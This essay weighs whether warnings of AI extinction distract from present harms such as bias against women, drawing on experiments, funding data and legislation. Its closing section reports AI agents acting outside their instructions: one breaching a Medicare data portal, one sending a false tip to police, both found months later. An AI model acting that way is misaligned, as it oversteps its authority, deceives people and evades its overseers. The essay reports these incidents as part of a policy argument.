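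An argument that counts only living people depends much more on the probability of catastrophe than Bostrom's does. Lowering the risk by 10^-8 saves a hundred million lives on his figures, but only 80 when counting just the eight billion people now alive. Someone who counts only the living can therefore reasonably put malaria first if they think the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but that is much harder to justify at 1%. The critics' doubts about the probabilities therefore matter more than their doubts about longtermism, because the remaining disagreement is over how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it.

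The list of people who signed the extinction statement supports the same conclusion. Many of them, including Hinton and Bengio, are not known as effective altruists. Crary cites Peter Singer, whose ethics inspired the movement, as a sceptic about longtermism because he wrote in 2021 that helping people out of poverty was as likely as almost anything else to improve the long-run future, but Singer still signed the statement in 2023.

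The source of the money also does not settle whether an argument is sound. Crary accepts that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere, which contradicts Shah-Dand's charge that the billionaires' concern is feigned. Crary rightly adds that sincerity does not prevent corruption, but in that case the reasoning has to be judged on its merits.

Money has a large effect on which arguments officials hear. A foundation that pays for researchers, conferences and Senate staff can make one set of concerns well developed and easy to find, while others depend on volunteers, as Women in AI Ethics did for its first four years. Even if everyone involved is honest and every paper is correct, a few donors will have chosen the subject. Crary objects that private foundations spend tax-exempt money on public questions with almost no accountability to voters. She points out that critics once said the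 same of the Ford Foundation, which now helps fund Shah-Dand's organisation, so the objection cannot apply only to donors who worry about extinction.

The criticism is strongest where private funders pay for people inside government. Loi and colleagues note that an arrangement like Katz's involves less disclosure than European lobbying rules usually require. Legislators could publish who pays the advisers on loan to them and hire more of their own, including people who study the harms AI does now. They could do both without first deciding whether the warnings about extinction are right.

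## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Shah-Dand's version of the distraction claim requires technology executives to be spreading fear on purpose, which is hard to prove. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make a stronger version in *AI and the falling sky* that doesn't depend on bad faith. They start from the fact that extinction makes a better headline than a biased loan decision. The press amplifies the danger, they argue, and people give it too much weight because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to correct them. Many of the warnings come from executives with money at stake and from effective altruists, who are mostly white men from rich countries. Meanwhile, biased algorithms, made-up answers, the displacement of artists, misinformation and lost privacy get less attention than they should, and the people they harm most have the least power to redirect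 the discussion.

Jecker and her colleagues ask for a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other dangers, including nuclear war and drug-resistant infections. They assert that attention has moved from present harms to extinction, but they don't measure the shift. If anything, a poll they cite is evidence against it. Nature asked 1,600 scientists in 2023 about AI tools in research, and 58% said the tools could entrench bias, while 55% said they could make fraud easier. However, because the poll was about research tools, respondents were unlikely to mention extinction.

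Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why warnings of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 60 of them on present harms. If the total is fixed and articles about extinction replace 20 of those 60, 40 remain. If articles about extinction instead bring in new readers and the total doubles to 200, present harms can fall to 35% of the coverage and still get 70 articles. A critic could then truthfully cite the falling share, and a defender the rising total. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety camp, thinks only evidence can decide between the two models. The answer may also differ between public concern, press coverage, money and law, because some of these are much closer to a fixed total than others.

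### Public concern

The best evidence is on public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

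The catastrophic headlines raised readers' ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. Those ratings instead rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the second of these increases was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi had corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

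One result favoured the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this just missed the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, with 4,800 participants, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judging by the reported p-value, the margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so the result is consistent with a drop of at most 0.2 points. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

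Other work is consistent with this. Häggström describes a 2023 experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety became more willing to support action on AI ethics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern grows when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. If these warnings have trouble holding people's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from other issues.

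This evidence doesn't show how editors, funders or legislators behave. A survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten each without choosing between them, but an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days. The experiments also began eight months after the extinction statement, so the control group had already lived through the coverage of 2023. They can measure the effect of five more headlines, but not the effect of all the earlier coverage.

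*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, overstated the result by concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, also treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

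### Press coverage and search interest

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, compared Google searches before, during and after that spring's burst of news about extinction. He followed 14 topics, all of them present harms or the people and organisations who work on them, and 11 drew more search interest afterwards than before. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity normally varies.

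ChatGPT was spreading at the same time and could explain all of that, so Grunewald also built a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI. For most topics, the effect of interest in existential risk was too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, seemed to increase because of it. The estimated effect was a loss of about 0.3 standard deviations for copyright and about 0.1 for "AI ethics" itself. The model assumes that nothing else affected both interest in existential risk and interest in these topics, which Grunewald admitted was false, so neither the gains nor the losses deserve much trust.

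His count of Twitter followers has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show why people followed. Prominent ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast as before, and Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan gained some of theirs in sudden jumps around the time of the extinction news or just after it. But reporters were quoting Bender that spring as a critic of the pause letter, so some of the new followers were probably interested in the dispute. Their interest did not necessarily help people the police had wrongly arrested.

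Extinction does not seem to have dominated news coverage since then. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with the research papers in a large catalogue of AI risks. Journalists gave more prominence than researchers to tangible harms such as misinformation and damage to the economy and the environment. Misuse by malicious people ranked second in the news and third in the papers. Nobody knows which articles editors would have run without the warnings about extinction.

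### Money

Grunewald found that two big funders of AI ethics were giving more. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it granted the League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to Gebru's institute DAIR went from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

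Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction statement. A more serious problem is that Grunewald listed grants to only three organisations, two of which have famous founders. Shah-Dand complains that philanthropists keep giving to groups that already have plenty, and larger grants to DAIR are consistent with that. They don't show whether a small organisation run by volunteers found it harder to raise money.

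The sums have grown since. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, pledged $500 million over five years to an initiative called Humanity AI. It is hard to see this as money lost to extinction research. The donors who fund AI safety mostly have separate budgets, so money moves from one cause to the other only if a particular donor changes their mind.

Shah-Dand is right to call funding for start-ups led by women dismal. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), an Australian study by Elise Stephenson, reports that all-female teams received 2% of start-up investment in 2025. But investors were choosing among companies, and fear of extinction is unlikely to have made them prefer those founded by men.

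### Law

In 2023 Grunewald could cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and elections. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and no one can tell from the order what Biden would have signed if nobody had been talking about extinction.

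Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is the best example of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. With only four slots, time given to one subject mostly came at the expense of others. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) complained that "alarmist narratives" were distracting from the everyday harms that technology does to women. The organisers had said at the outset that they thought national governments and existing international talks could deal better with bias and misinformation.

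Grunewald defended the choice by comparing it with environmental summits, which put climate change ahead of litter because climate change crosses borders. The comparison is weak, since deepfakes cross borders too. He was rightly unsure about the popular argument that environmentalists don't accuse climate campaigners of distracting from present damage. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people do think climate change has overshadowed it.

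Away from the summit, there is less sign that warnings of extinction crowd out attention to present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper relies on Grunewald for broader trends, so it doesn't independently confirm his findings. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots within about two weeks of each other.

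State legislators in general seem to have paid little attention to the subject. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports from US state AI committees with research papers on how people interact with computers. It found that 48% of the papers discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human ones. None of the committee reports did, though 44% discussed misinformation. Committee reports are not laws, but legislators can't be spending much time on a danger they never mention.

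The fate of Biden's order matters more than any of this, because both camps lost. In his first week back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that scrapped Biden's measures on both safety and rights, according to *The death of inclusive AI?*, an ANU interview with the researcher Thao Phan.

### Enthusiasm for AI as a rival explanation

Excitement about AI may have done more than fear of it to push present harms aside, which would also explain that loss. Shah-Dand herself told DeepDive that the popularity of generative AI had overshadowed AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear, and they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom.

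Governments have put economic growth first. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, a podcast episode from February 2026, the host describes joining the Canadian government's task force on AI strategy, where only four of the thirty members were there to work on safety and the rest wanted to talk about growth. This is the account of one of those four, but it is consistent with what happened in Washington and with Britain's decision to drop bias from the remit of its AI institute.

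A month later, in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the same podcast said the public had stopped talking about extinction because people had started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties. If warnings of extinction had been the main obstacle to action on present harms, that action should have become easier as the warnings faded, but it mostly became harder. The United States also changed presidents in the meantime, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that the warnings distract from present harms.

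Critics reasonably reply that fear and excitement are not really separate. A Nature editorial argued in 2023 that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race for them. This reply has some merit, since people who feared AI helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. But it also means that present harms are competing with the race itself, which would go on even if everyone stopped mentioning extinction. Häggström therefore sees the two camps as natural allies against the accelerationists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) likewise found that both camps support many of the same policies.

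By September 2026 policymakers had begun to take AI safety seriously again, and Kim (2026), in *AI’s Anti-Woman Problem*, urged them not to neglect bias, particularly bias against women. Her warning is fair because, if regulators have only recently returned to safety and have few staff, a new programme for testing dangerous models could well take people away from checking how lenders set their prices.

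### Harms to women in 2026

They have plenty to check. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a large American online lender whose pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified, so the lender profited by overcharging them. In another study, researchers described to GPT-4 a patient who was short of breath because of a blood clot in the lungs, and the model ranked panic or anxiety higher as a diagnosis when the patient was a woman. A doctor who accepted that ranking could miss a potentially fatal clot, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may do better.

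The institute also reports on two tools that courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Police rearrested women less often than men with the same score. As a hypothetical example, if police rearrest 40% of men who score seven but only 30% of women who do, a judge who reads a seven as a 40% risk will overestimate the risk for women with that score, even though the tool applies the same formula to everyone.

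Some newer evidence supports Shah-Dand where her own image-generator test was weak. Researchers found that language models mostly produced men when asked for an "intelligent" person and mostly women when asked for a "beautiful" one. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports a University of Washington study in which six leading models left female characters almost entirely out of stories about animals. These models are current, and the real sex ratio of a profession can't excuse the result, because animals have no professions.

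In documented cases of sexual images made or shared without consent, nine in ten victims are women. In May 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish such images, including deepfakes. The Gender Equity Policy Institute says that legislators are acting on the most publicized harms while largely missing the wider pattern. This supports one part of the distraction claim, since publicity evidently affects which harms legislators address. But unfair loan pricing would get little publicity in any year, because a woman who pays too much for a loan sees only her own interest rate. The unfairness becomes visible when somebody compares thousands of borrowers.

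### AI agents that exceed their instructions

The distraction claim also assumes a clear line between existing harms and imagined dangers. Whittaker drew that line sharply in 2023, when she called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Bristow and colleagues think the two camps disagree most about how likely AI agents are to escape human control.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July one of Anthropic's Claude models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in October.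 The tip was marked as spam, and the police objected that detecting and reporting the incident had taken two months.

These are present harms, and they came from systems acting outside their instructions, which the safety camp had been warning about. Stephenson's study already lists "unchecked AI action", including systems that break out of test environments, among its 20 gendered harms, alongside job losses and online harassment.

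The incidents in Canberra and Philadelphia show that agents exceed their instructions on real systems and that months can pass before the people affected find out. Neither incident shows that extinction is likely. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to be far more capable, pursue a damaging goal for a long time and defeat every attempt to stop it, and nothing like that happened in either case. A legal duty to report such incidents within days would help people whose records are held behind a government portal, and would give early warning to anyone worried about losing control of a much stronger system.
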